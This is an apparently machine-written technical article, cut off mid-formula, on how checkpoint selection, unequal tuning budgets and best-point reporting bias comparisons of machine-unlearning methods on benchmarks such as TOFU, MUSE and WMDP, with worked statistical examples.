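# Checkpoint selection leakage and unequal tuning effort in comparisons of unlearning methods

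## How two unlearning methods are compared, and where choices enter

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses some chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Someone may invoke the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to have private details deleted, a publisher may object to a model that recites its books, and a developer may want a model to know less about making pathogens. Many unlearning methods for language models now exist, and papers rank them in tables with one row per method. Each row reports results for a single copy of a model, which the experimenters usually picked from many they had trained, and how they picked it can determine which method ranks first.

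The *forget set* is the collection of examples, or the topic, whose knowledge the model should lose. The *retain set* holds the examples or topics whose knowledge it should keep. In principle, deleting the forget set from the training data and training again from the beginning solves the task perfectly. This produces the *retrained model*, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, define unlearning as making the existing model behave like the retrained one. But retraining a large model takes about as much compute as the original training, which is why researchers develop unlearning methods. To make retraining practical, they often work on a small scale. They fine-tune a finished model (train it a little further) on some new material, then try to remove part of that material from the model. Producing a retrained model then takes only one more round of fine-tuning.

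### Methods and benchmarks

Most methods adjust the model's weights by further training. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the common form as

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\ell_f$ is a loss that falls as the model forgets the forget set $D_f$, $\ell_r$ is a loss that rises when the model gets worse on the retain set $D_r$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts against the first. The methods that recur in comparisons differ mainly in what they put in for the two losses:

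- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, raising the model's prediction error there, and has no retain term.
- Gradient difference, or GradDiff, does the same while training normally on the retain set.
- The KL variant swaps that normal training for a penalty on how far the model's word probabilities on retain-set text drift from the original model's (the KL divergence measures the gap between two probability distributions).
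- NPO, negative preference optimization, pushes down the probability of each forget-set answer relative to what the original model gave it, and pushes less as that ratio shrinks.
- SimNPO, from *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), drops the original model from NPO's formula and corrects for the length of the answer instead.
- RMU, representation misdirection for unlearning, steers the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a random vector and holds those on retain-set text near their old values.

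Three benchmarks supply most of the data. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. A model first learns all 4,000 pairs. The unlearning method then trains it on a forget set made up of the pairs for 2, 10 or 20 authors. The benchmark tests forgetting with the same forget-set questions, adding reworded and false answers, and tests what the model has kept with questions about the other invented authors, real authors and world facts.

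*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses running text. The forget set the method trains on is either BBC news articles, with other articles as the retain set, or the Harry Potter books, with pages from a fan wiki as the retain set. The scores measure how closely the model continues passages of the forgotten text, how well it answers questions derived from them, and whether an outsider can detect that the text was in the training data.

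WMDP concerns hazardous knowledge that models already have from their original training. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) supply biology papers and GitHub documents as forget sets and use general Wikipedia text as the retain set. Held-out multiple-choice questions measure forgetting, and general exams such as MMLU measure the model's other knowledge. The version that Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) describe in *OpenUnlearning* has 3,668 of these multiple-choice questions.

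TOFU and WMDP are both still in use, for instance in *ICCU* (2026). TOFU, unlike WMDP, uses the same questions for training and scoring. The *test forget metric* is the number a paper reports as evidence of forgetting on either benchmark.

### One comparison from start to finish

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a good example because it documents nearly every step of its comparison of nine unlearning methods on models that take both images and text. Two of those methods, GradDiff and NPO, applied to one of the models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, are enough to show the procedure.

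Before any training, the experimenter divides the data, choosing what counts as a test question and whether to hold out a *validation split*, which is data used for making decisions and excluded from the reported scores. Chew and colleagues assigned 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits to either the forget set or the retain set, with five training images and ten test images for each. They had no validation split because five images were too few to divide again. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) used 15 percent of its evaluation data for validation and the other 85 percent for the test.

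The experimenters next choose which values of each method to vary, over what range, and how many runs to do. A *configuration* is one full setting of a method's adjustable values, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the weight $\lambda$. They ran GradDiff with four learning rates, from $10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$. They ran NPO with the same four and also tried three values of $\beta$, a number in its formula. Since they varied one value at a time, NPO had six distinct configurations. A set of runs like this for one method is a *sweep*, and the number of runs or the computing time used to tune a method is its *search budget*. Maini and colleagues used one learning rate for all their methods and did no search, whereas *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a comparison on image classifiers, used 300 trial runs for each method.

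Chew and colleagues trained each run for eight epochs, or passes through the training data, with one fixed random seed, the number that determines the order of the data and other chance elements. The experimenter chooses both the length of the run and the number of seeds, and can also save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model at that point, after every epoch. With eight checkpoints per run, GradDiff has 32 candidate models for each group of concepts and NPO has 48.

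Each candidate needs a score that combines forgetting and retention. Chew and colleagues averaged six measures on the retain set, averaged the same six on the forget set, and subtracted the second average from the first, using only the training images. A checkpoint with 70 on the retain set and 20 on the forget set would score 50, and one with 60 and 5 would score 55. Subtraction weights the two averages equally, so a checkpoint that loses ten points of wanted knowledge still scores higher if it also loses more than ten points of unwanted knowledge. Other experimenters set a minimum for retention. *μ²-Bench* (2026) sought settings at which every method kept its retain-set score at a threshold of 90 percent of the model's score before unlearning.

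One checkpoint per method has to go into the table, and the stated rule for choosing it is the *selection rule*. Chew and colleagues used a two-stage rule. For each configuration, they took the best epoch in each of four groups of concepts, averaged those four scores, and kept the configuration with the highest average. Within that configuration, they then reported the best epoch for each group. Many papers give less detail. *MLUBench* (2026) describes a grid search for each baseline (an existing method used for comparison) and reports the "best-performing" configuration. Readers need to know which score and which data determined the best configuration, because "best-performing" could describe either a careful procedure or a careless one.

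A selection rule can also use information that would be unavailable in practice, which is called *oracle selection*. For example, the search in *Deep Unlearn* minimized, among other things, the gap in accuracy between the unlearned model and a retrained one. A user who had the retrained model would use it instead of an unlearned one.

Finally, the experimenter ranks the rows. Chew and colleagues again subtracted the average forget score from the average retain score, this time on the test images. Dorna and colleagues instead took the harmonic mean of scores for forgetting, privacy and general ability, which is low if any one of the three is low. This choice can change which of two methods ranks higher, even when the models are the same.

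### Why unlearning is unusually exposed

All of machine learning involves choices of this sort. Three features of unlearning make them weigh more.

The same weights carry the wanted and the unwanted knowledge, so training that damages one tends to damage the other. As a run goes on, forget-set scores fall and retain-set scores tend to fall with them. An early checkpoint therefore tends to show better retention and a later one more forgetting, even though the method is the same. If a paper compares an early checkpoint of one method with a late checkpoint of another, the difference in scores partly reflects when each run was stopped.

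Gradient ascent gives the experimenter no clear place to stop, because the error it increases has no upper limit. In ordinary training, error on held-out data usually falls, flattens and eventually starts to rise, and that turn is a reasonable stopping point. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple classifier. If $p$ is the probability that the model still gives to the correct label of a forget-set example $x$, the push on the weights for that label is $(1-p)\,x$. As $p$ approaches zero, the push approaches $x$, so examples the model has already forgotten keep moving the weights at close to full strength.

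NPO softens this. Write $r$ for the ratio of the answer's present probability to its original probability. The NPO loss on that answer is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right),$$

and differentiating it gives the gradient-ascent push multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor equals 1 at the start, when $r=1$, and shrinks to zero as $r$ does. It can shrink slowly, though. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Lee and colleagues fixed for MUSE, an answer that has become a thousand times less likely still pushes with about two thirds of the original force. So NPO buys the experimenter time, and someone still has to decide when the run is over.

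Finally, more forgetting is not always better. Lee and colleagues distinguish *under-unlearning*, where the model's error on the forgotten text stays too low, from *over-unlearning*, where it becomes abnormally high. Both can reveal what was meant to be forgotten. If a model predicts one patient's record far worse than comparable records it never saw, it has clearly been altered. An unlearned model should perform on the forgotten text as the retrained model would, and that model rarely scores zero, since some answers can be guessed from general knowledge. On a four-option test like WMDP, blind guessing gets 25 percent, and a score well below that suggests the model is still using information about the right answers to avoid them.

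For these reasons, the best checkpoint to report is often partway through a run, and experimenters find it by looking at scores. The comparison therefore depends heavily on which scores they use and how thoroughly they search for each method.

### Three ways the table can mislead

Suppose a team invents a method called Fade and compares it with an older baseline. The test has 200 four-option questions on the forget set and another 200 on the retain set. The team tries 40 configurations of Fade and saves five checkpoints from each, which makes 200 candidates. For the baseline, it runs one configuration, copied from the original paper, and takes the final checkpoint. Fade's reported accuracy on the forget set is 27 percent and the baseline's is 33, with nearly equal retain scores, so Fade wins by six points.

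*Selection leakage* is choosing a checkpoint or configuration using the same data and metric that the paper then reports. The team scored all 200 Fade candidates on the 200 forget-set questions, excluded those with poor retain scores, and reported the lowest remaining score. That score is partly luck, because a candidate that happened to miss a few extra questions was more likely to be chosen. On 200 new questions about the same topic, the chosen checkpoint scores 31, four points higher than the reported score. This difference is *selection bias*, the part of a chosen score's advantage that disappears on new questions. Its size depends on the number of candidates and questions. Researchers disagree about whether choosing by forget-set scores is a fault when the task is to erase exactly those examples.

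Tuning effort is unequal when one method gets a larger search than another, or a search that suits it better, and the resulting difference in scores looks like a difference between the methods. Fade had 40 configurations, while the baseline had one, which its inventors had chosen for another model. With 40 configurations of its own and a validation split to choose among them, the baseline scores 30 on the fresh questions at the same retain score as before, and beats Fade by a point. Fresh questions alone would not have revealed this problem, because they would have given an accurate score for a badly tuned baseline.

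Best-point reporting means showing only the best result of a sweep. Suppose the team now uses equal budgets and a proper validation split but still prints one row per method. The reader cannot see that 36 of Fade's 40 configurations either forgot almost nothing or ruined the retain score, while most of the baseline's 40 landed close to its best. Someone with a different model and money for three runs would probably do better with the baseline, even if further improvement had put Fade back on top of the table. The single row also hides the tradeoff between forgetting and retention, so a method that wins at a high retain score may lose to the same rival when a user can accept a little more damage.

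## What picking the best score does to the reported number

In the invented example of Fade, the team reported a forget accuracy of 27 percent for a checkpoint that scored 31 percent on new questions. A search improves the reported score both by finding settings that are better and by finding settings that scored well on the test by chance. The two effects are easy to confuse because they are combined in a single number, but a short calculation separates them.

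### Gain and luck in the best of K runs

Suppose a team runs one method under $K$ configurations and scores each one. Let $q$ be a configuration's true quality, meaning the score it would get with an unlimited supply of questions about the topic, counted so that higher is better. The measured score is

$$x = q + e,$$

where $e$ is the sampling error that comes from asking a limited number of questions. Assume that $q$ varies between configurations with standard deviation $t$, that $e$ has standard deviation $s$, and that both follow the normal bell curve independently of each other. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$.

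Let $m(K)$ be the average value of the highest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.51 for 100. The best measured score is therefore on average $m(K)\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$ above a typical configuration's score.

Only part of that lead is real. With normal distributions, a fraction $t^2/(t^2+s^2)$ of any configuration's lead reflects true quality on average, and the rest is error. Multiplying the lead by each fraction gives

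$$\text{real gain} = m(K)\,\frac{t^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}, \qquad \text{selection bias} = m(K)\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}.$$

*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) arrives at the second expression, in different notation, as one case of a general model of choices made by fallible judges.

If all configurations are equally good, $t$ is zero, the real gain vanishes and the bias is $m(K)\,s$. As $t$ grows, the bias shrinks because true differences have more influence on which configuration scores best. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) gives a similar result for scores that accumulate over time, where differences in true quality can only lower the bias, so it is largest when the candidates are equally good. The bell-curve assumption affects the size of the bias, but not whether it exists. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the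 highest of two or more independent scores from the same distribution exceeds that distribution's average in expectation, whatever its shape, as long as the scores vary.

$m(K)$ rises quickly over the first few runs and then slowly. Going from one run to ten adds 1.54, and going from ten to 100 adds less than 1. The comparison by Chew and colleagues had 32 candidates for GradDiff and 48 for NPO. If the candidates were all independent, $m(K)$ would be 2.07 for GradDiff and 2.23 for NPO, a small difference. For a baseline with one run, $m(K)$ is zero.

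### A forget set of 100 questions

For questions marked right or wrong, the sampling error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 100 forget questions and a true accuracy near 0.30, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.0021} \approx 0.046$, or almost five percentage points.

*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) reports errors of this size. With 100 forget questions per benchmark, it puts the standard error of a difference between two accuracies at about 0.04 to 0.05. The error would be larger, about 0.065, for two independently tested models with accuracies near 0.30, but the paper mostly compares models where one answered nearly everything correctly, and the error shrinks near 0 and 1. On one benchmark, MLLMU-Bench, the original model answered 18.9 percent of the forget questions correctly and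 the retrained model answered 6.2 percent. An ideal unlearning method could therefore lower the score by only 12.7 points, and the paper concludes that this range is too narrow for forget accuracy to rank methods.

Suppose a team sweeps 27 configurations, such as every combination of three learning rates, three loss weights and three run lengths. The questions are open-ended, so guessing sets no minimum accuracy, and all 27 configurations preserve the retain score equally well. The team picks the configuration with the lowest forget accuracy.

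If all 27 checkpoints have a true accuracy of 30 percent, the best one looks about $2.0 \times 4.6 = 9$ points better than it is. The team reports about 21 percent, but the same checkpoint scores about 30 percent on fresh questions. Choosing between just two runs also has an effect. *Valuing Winners* (2026) gives an exact formula for its size when the estimates are normal, which reduces to $s/\sqrt{\pi}$ when both have the same standard error $s$, or 2.6 points here.

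If the configurations differ, with $t = 0.10$, then $\sqrt{t^2+s^2} = \sqrt{0.0100+0.0021} = 0.11$. The real gain is $2.0 \times 0.0100/0.11$, about 18 points, and the selection bias is $2.0 \times 0.0021/0.11$, about 4 points. The team reports 8 percent for a checkpoint whose true accuracy is 12 percent. Most of the reported improvement is real because the configurations differ by much more than the test's error.

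These figures are slightly too large because the normal approximation allows accuracies below zero. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* that this approximation may be unreliable for forget accuracies near 0 or 1. Using a distribution confined between 0 and 1 lowers the figures to roughly 16 and 3.

A rival method with a single run has no such advantage. Suppose the rival is the same method under another name, and the team tries one configuration picked at random. Its expected score is 30 percent, with no gain or bias from selection. The table then shows 8 percent against 30 percent, a 22-point difference between identical methods.

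Selection also biases the retain score when that score is used to choose the winner. Suppose all 27 candidates have a true forget accuracy of 30 percent and a true retain accuracy of 90 percent, each measured on 100 questions, and the team maximizes retain accuracy minus forget accuracy. The error variances of the forget and retain scores, 0.0021 and 0.0009, add up to 0.0030, and the winning difference comes out about 11 points too high. The bias divides in proportion to the variances, so the forget accuracy looks nearly 8 points too low and the retain accuracy about 3 points too high. Requiring a minimum retain score does not avoid the bias, since some candidates pass only by luck.

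The error falls only with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the bias among equally good candidates takes four times as many questions. Experiments that vary the forget set show a similar pattern. In *RULER* (2026), one unlearning measure had a standard deviation of up to 0.112 across draws of forget sets with 12 or fewer examples, and at most 0.015 with 1,000 or more. Requests to delete one person's data tend to involve forget sets at the small end of that range.

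### Shared questions and neighbouring checkpoints

The formula treats the errors of the 27 runs as independent, but in an unlearning sweep they are correlated because every run is tested on the same questions. If the test happens to contain many hard questions, all the forget accuracies will be low together. Only the part of the error that differs between runs can influence which run is chosen.

If the errors of any two runs have correlation $\rho$, the formulas still hold with $s^2$ replaced by $s^2(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the bias among equally good configurations drops from 9 points to 6.5, and in the case with $t = 0.10$ it drops from 4 points to 2. The shared error remains in the reported number and can raise or lower it, but adds no bias on average.

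For equally accurate runs there is an easy way to estimate the correlation. Count the share $d$ of questions on which two runs disagree, one being right and the other wrong. Then

$$1-\rho = \frac{d}{2p(1-p)}.$$

At 30 percent accuracy, independent runs would disagree on 42 of 100 questions. If they disagree on only 10, then $1-\rho$ is about 0.24 and the bias for the best of 27 is about 4.5 points, half the original figure. This correlation is also the reason for comparing two checkpoints question by question, as *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) does with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where they disagree.

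Checkpoints from one run resemble each other even more closely. A model gives mostly the same answers after a few additional training steps, so five checkpoints provide fewer than five independent chances at a high score. Saving five from each of 27 runs gives 135 candidates. If they were all independent, $m$ would be about 2.6, and if each run counted only once, it would be 2.0. The actual value is between these, and the uncertainty is modest because $m$ grows so slowly. In the Fade example, 200 independent and equally good candidates on 200 questions would have produced a bias of about 9 points. The invented figure of 4 is lower to allow for real differences in quality between candidates and for this kind of overlap.

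Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much picking the top model overstates its score on 14 language-model benchmarks, none of them about unlearning. They ranked the models on a random half of the tasks, rescored them on the other half, and repeated this 200 times per benchmark. The top model's two scores differed by 2.38 points on average. To estimate the overstatement on the full leaderboards, they repeatedly drew smaller samples of tasks and reranked the models on each, keeping all the models' results on a task together to preserve shared errors. The two largest estimates, 3.86 and 3.07 points, came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

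Xu and colleagues used results from 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and estimated that the leaders' score of 79.2 percent was too high by 0.90 points. The simple formula, which treats the systems as independent and equally good, would give about five points. It can therefore be wrong by a factor of five when the candidates differ in ability and face the same tasks. A team that keeps question-level results for its whole sweep is better off resampling them, as Xu and colleagues did. Their correction reduced the discrepancy in the split-half test from 2.38 points to 0.73. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives another way to draw valid conclusions about a selected winner, however the candidates depend on one another.

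Dependence between questions, by contrast, makes $s$ larger. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a benchmark for removing items from the memory of AI agents, has groups of questions about the same profile and dialogue history. It computes error bars by resampling whole groups, and neighbouring ranks are often indistinguishable. TOFU has a similar structure, with 20 questions per invented author. By the formula Arbuzov uses for averages of correlated judgments, $k$ items with correlation $r$ carry as much information as $k/[1+(k-1)r]$ independent ones. If answers about one author had a correlation of just 0.1, 20 questions would carry as much information as about seven independent ones, and a forget set of 20 authors would have the equivalent of about 140 independent questions instead of 400. At 30 percent accuracy, this would raise the standard error from 2.3 points to 3.9. The correction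 matters when a paper claims that a method would do equally well on other authors, but not when the goal is only to erase these particular authors, because they are then not a sample.

### Luck that fresh questions cannot remove

Repeating the same configuration with a different random seed gives a different model, which may forget more or less. The measured score therefore has a third term, $x = q + r + e$, where $r$ is how far this run deviates from what its configuration usually produces.

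Whether $r$ counts as luck depends on the claim. If someone will deploy this exact checkpoint, $r$ is part of its quality and will persist on fresh questions. It is luck for someone who wants to use the method on another model, and detecting it requires new runs. Suppose that 27 equally good configurations have a run-to-run standard deviation of 5 points, alongside the 4.6 points of sampling error. The best run appears about 13.6 points better than average. Retesting it on fresh questions removes about 6 of those points, and rerunning its configuration with new seeds removes the remaining 7 or so.

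Lanyon and colleagues measured this variation by training 75 image classifiers from different seeds and unlearning each one ten times. After the UNSIR method removed a whole class, forget accuracy had a standard deviation of about 6 points between starting models and 5 points between unlearning runs on the same model. With the Random Labels method, it hardly varied. In a small test on TOFU, using five starting models and the two-author forget set, individual results for gradient ascent spanned nearly the full range of possible outcomes.

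Their algebra explains why repeating only the unlearning step is not enough. With $I$ starting models and $J$ unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{unlearn}}^2}{J}\right).$$

Raising $J$ shrinks only the second term. Most sweeps start every run from the same trained model, so a configuration may score best because it suits that model.

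### When more search makes the model worse

In the formula, the real gain always grows with the number of runs. In practice, more tuning can reduce the real gain, as Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed with ordinary classifiers in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They built an artificial problem for which they could calculate the true error, drew 1,000 data sets of 64 examples, and tuned a classifier on each by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and scores on the rest. The cross-validation error fell throughout the tuning, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because later steps fitted the settings to chance patterns in the sample.

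The same thing happened on real data when there were more settings to tune. They compared a simple version of the classifier with a flexible one with a separate setting for every input feature. On a heart-disease data set, the flexible version scored better on the tuning criterion but had a much higher test error, 22.8 percent against 16.7 percent. They argue that the danger is greatest with little data and many settings. An unlearning team with 40 forget questions and a dozen adjustable values is in that position.

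Cawley and Talbot also measured how much careless selection lowers the reported error. In one protocol, they chose the settings once using all the data, then estimated the error by cross-validation with those settings fixed. In the other, they chose the settings again in every round, without using the data held out for scoring. The first protocol gave a lower error on all 13 benchmarks, by between 0.02 and 1.19 points, even though they tuned only two values. The largest difference was on a breast-cancer data set where three competing classifiers, all properly evaluated, had error rates within about 0.2 points of each other.

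### What fresh questions and equal budgets each remove

We can test the remedies on the earlier example of a method compared with itself, with the two entries labeled A and B. Both have an average forget accuracy of 30 percent, configurations that differ with $t = 0.10$, and independent errors on 100 questions.

| Runs for A and B | Questions used for the reported score | A | B | Lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
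| 27 and 1 | the ones used to choose | 8 | 30 | 22 |
| 27 and 1 | fresh | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| 27 and 27 | the ones used to choose | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 27 and 27 | fresh | 12 | 12 | 0 |

If a team makes its choices on a validation split and reports scores on fresh questions, A's score is corrected from 8 to 12, but A still leads by 18 points, entirely because of its larger search. Giving both methods the same search budget removes the lead but leaves both scores 4 points too good. If all the configurations had been equally good, the lead in the first row would have been 9 points, and either remedy alone would have removed it.

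A user who repeats the search of 27 runs and selects among them with an equally good test can expect the same 18-point improvement. A user who can do only three runs should expect about 8 points. But A's lead does not support the claim that it is a better method than B.

Equal budgets cancel the selection bias in the third row only because A and B are identical. If B were less sensitive to its settings, with $t = 0.02$ and the same sampling error of 4.6 points, its best of 27 would have a real gain of 1.6 points and a selection bias of 8.4 points, compared with a bias of 3.8 points for A. B could then rank first in the table even if the chosen version of A were truly four points better.

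Cawley and Talbot found an imbalance of this kind in a protocol that many earlier papers had used. The protocol tuned each classifier on the first five splits of a data set, then used the median settings for all the splits. It inflated the measured performance of kernel ridge regression significantly more than that of a Gaussian process classifier on five of the 13 benchmarks, even though both were tuned the same way.

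## Deciding which data and metrics may guide the choices

Unlearning researchers disagree about which data and metrics a team may use to score the candidates in a sweep. Dorna and colleagues defend tuning on the forget set. Researchers normally keep test data out of tuning so that they can measure how a model performs on new inputs. In TOFU and MUSE, however, the developer knows the forget set in advance and wants to remove exactly that material, so Dorna and colleagues consider repeated checks against it "a permissible approach to ensure thorough forgetting before deployment". They object to tuning on scores that require a retrained model or a set of comparable examples that the original model never saw, because a real developer would usually have neither.

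Chew and colleagues consider it a basic error to score methods on their training examples, and their own results table reports scores on new images of the same concepts. Of the eight earlier multimodal benchmarks they reviewed, five report forgetting and retention on the same examples the methods trained on. The other three only partly separate training and test data.

Both teams pick checkpoints using forget-set examples that the method has trained on. They disagree about whether the published score can also come from those examples, and the answer depends on what the developer wants to remove.

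### When the forget set is the whole target

Suppose a model has memorized 50 credit card numbers and the developer must remove them. The developer cares only about these 50 numbers, which are not a sample of a larger set, so it is sensible to try 100 checkpoints and release one that reveals none of them. Chew and colleagues concede that scoring on the training set may be adequate for card numbers and passwords. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for testing unlearning on image classifiers, chooses its test images according to the task. It tests the removal of a class, such as all cats, on unseen images of that class, and the removal of randomly chosen training images on those same images.

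Even in the simple case, a model that doesn't output a card number under one prompt may output it under another. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which rewording the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold. TOFU's fixed questions are only some of the ways to ask about its fictitious authors. The case for tuning and reporting on the same questions is therefore weaker for TOFU than for a list of card numbers.

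Dorna and colleagues mention only TOFU and MUSE in their argument, and it does not extend to hazardous knowledge, which WMDP tests. WMDP's multiple-choice questions cover only a sample of the field, so a model that misses them may still answer others. A developer can freely use the forget-set papers and write questions from them to guide the tuning. But using the benchmark's own questions to choose a checkpoint, and then reporting accuracy on them, is selection leakage.

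Their argument also covers only the forgetting half of the score. Nobody can list everything a model should still know after unlearning, so a few hundred retain-set questions have to represent all of it. All the usual reasons for holding out data therefore apply to retention, even when the forget set is a list of card numbers.

A ranking of unlearning methods has to generalize further than a result about a single deletion. Readers want to know which method to use on other forget sets, so for that purpose TOFU's fictitious author profiles and the runs are both samples.

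### Choosing on training data alone

The safest way to keep test questions from influencing the choice is to use only the data the method trains on. Chew and colleagues chose every configuration and checkpoint this way, which left all ten test images per concept for the final score.

The drawback is that training examples give a misleading picture of a model that has overfitted to them. In the case they present as representative, accuracy on the forget set was well below its test value when they measured it on the training images, while accuracy on the retain set was above its test value. Both errors raise their selection score, retain minus forget, so the rule favours candidates that overfit. Take two invented checkpoints:

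| Checkpoint | Retain, training | Forget, training | Selection score | Retain, test | Forget, test | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 70 | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| B | 74 | 15 | 59 | 72 | 22 | 50 |

The rule picks A. Its test score of 35 is valid for A, but the same method could have scored 50. A competing method that overfits less would lose fewer points under this rule, so the table would partly rank methods by how well their training scores predict their test scores.

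With the same data and settings, Chew and colleagues found a much larger gap between training and test scores for questions with an image than for questions in text alone. Unlearning may generalize better in text, but the text questions also differ less between the two splits. A text item in the test split asks for the same fact as its training item, such as the country where Berlin Cathedral stands, in slightly different words. The image version of the test item also has a photograph that was not in the training split. A small gap between scores on a question and its paraphrase is weak evidence that the fact is gone.

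Testing only on new images can also be misleading. RMU cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with unseen images from 88.8 to 2.5 percent, but on text-only versions, which name the concept, only from 86.3 to 83.9 percent. The model had kept the knowledge but lost the link between it and the picture. A team that tested on held-out images but asked no text questions would have approved this checkpoint.

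Chew and colleagues had too few training images for a validation set, but they recommend using one for larger benchmarks. They could have taken validation images from the test side of their 5:10 train-test split. Moving two of the ten test images would have raised the standard error of the test scores by about 12 percent if the images were independent, which seems acceptable.

### Holding out part of the evaluation questions

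*Revisiting the Past* introduced MSA, a method that subtracts an estimate of the forget set's effect from the model's weights. The paper splits TOFU and the book half of MUSE 15:85 between validation and test. It also uses RESTOR, a benchmark that trains false facts about well-known entities into a model and then tests whether unlearning restores the true ones. The validation set there is 10 percent of 1,051 questions, or about 105.

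A small validation set makes the choice of configuration noisy. If the split is proportional, 15 percent of TOFU's three forget sets is 6, 30 and 60 questions. At a true accuracy of 30 percent, the standard errors are about 19, 8 and 6 points. The formula for the real gain from a search can be applied to 27 configurations whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points. Choosing among them on 100 questions improves the true score by about 18 points, choosing on 60 by about 17, and choosing on six by about 9, half the gain from 100. *Revisiting the Past* compared up to 60 candidates per baseline on the six-question set, although its selection score also included measures of retained knowledge, which are based on more questions.

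Related questions can also end up on both sides of the split. If a question is in the validation set and its paraphrase is in the test set, a checkpoint that happens to miss one will probably miss the other, so some of the luck carries over into the reported score. Keeping all the questions about an author on one side prevents this but leaves less information for choosing a checkpoint. If answers about the same author have a correlation of 0.1, 60 questions spread evenly over 20 authors give about as much information as 50 independent questions. With 20 questions on each of three authors, that falls to about 21, and the standard error rises from 6.5 points to 10.

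In TOFU, the unlearning method trains on every question-answer pair in the forget set, so a validation split contains no questions that are new to the model. The split can remove selection bias from the test score, but it cannot show whether the model has forgotten the facts or only those wordings. Chew and colleagues used new test items but had no validation set. A comparison of methods for removing a concept needs both a validation set and new test items.

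The test score also has to exclude the validation questions, but the TOFU results in *Revisiting the Past* appear to include them. On the two-author forget set, NPO's forgetting score is 0.60, which is 24 out of the full 40 questions. Removing the six validation questions would leave 34, and no score out of 34 rounds to 0.60. The nearest are 20 (0.59) and 21 (0.62). Scores on the larger forget sets also fit the full totals of 200 and 400 questions. The effect is probably small, because the validation questions make up only 15 percent of the total. If luck raises the chosen checkpoint's validation score by 10 points, the published score rises by 1.5 points.

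Writing a separate validation set takes more work but avoids splitting the evaluation set. *LLM unbranding* (2026), a paper on removing a commercial brand from a model's answers, uses a separate validation set for each brand, built the same way as the full evaluation set but smaller. Configurations are rejected if their answers score below 4.5 out of 5 for quality on any of the forget, retain or world-facts questions, and a fixed formula picks the best of the rest. Only the chosen model goes on to the full evaluation.

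### Tuning on one forget set and reporting on others

A team can also hold out whole deletion tasks by tuning on one forget set, fixing the configuration, and reporting results on others. This comes closest to testing how a method with published settings will do on a new request, which is what readers want to know. It also shows whether the tuned result depended on a lucky run or a lucky set of evaluation questions.

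Yoo, Han and colleagues (2026) partly followed this plan in *PeriUn*. Their method unlearns only the forget-set images the original model is least confident about. They ran the search on one forget set and one trained model, then used the chosen values in all their experiments, which had three forget sets of 3,000 images and three initializations. If their averages cover all nine combinations, one ninth of each average comes from the case they tuned on, and they could have left that case out and still had eight to average.

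Their results show how poorly settings tuned on one case can work on others. In one experiment, they added their method to a GradDiff-type baseline. When the method kept the least confident 30 percent of the forget-set images, the average score was 75.7 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 1.4. At 50 percent, with settings from the same kind of search, the average was 67.4 and the standard deviation 36.7. At least one run must have failed almost completely, which the search on a single case had not revealed.

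Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) measure this more directly in *UnAct*. UnAct removes a class from an image classifier by weakening the internal units that respond most strongly to its images. For one model, a vision transformer, they chose the configuration on one class and tested it on five, including that one. The score is the distance from a retrained model in percentage points, so lower is better. It averaged 11.5 over all five classes and 13.6 over the four not used for tuning, which implies about 3 on the tuned class. Part of that difference comes from the class itself. An older method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), also did better on it, scoring about 26, against 36 on the other four. UnAct led SSD by roughly 22 points with or without the tuned class, so the tuning affected the reported distance but not the ranking.

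Settings tuned on one forget set may not work on another. A configuration that removes knowledge of two obscure authors may remove too little about a famous one, and a method that needs adjusting for each request will do badly under this protocol, even if the adjustment is easy. Whether that is unfair depends on the intended use. A company that handles thousands of deletion requests needs fixed settings, but a laboratory that removes knowledge of pathogens once, before a release, can tune for that task, so results from per-task tuning are more relevant to it.

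### Choosing with a retrained model

In unlearning, oracle selection usually relies on a retrained model. Yoo and colleagues scored their candidates by closeness to one. Muizz and colleagues did the same in their main experiments on a smaller classifier, ResNet-18. For each method and data set they took the configuration with the smallest

$$\Delta = |A_r - A_r^{\text{gold}}| + |A_f - A_f^{\text{gold}}|,$$

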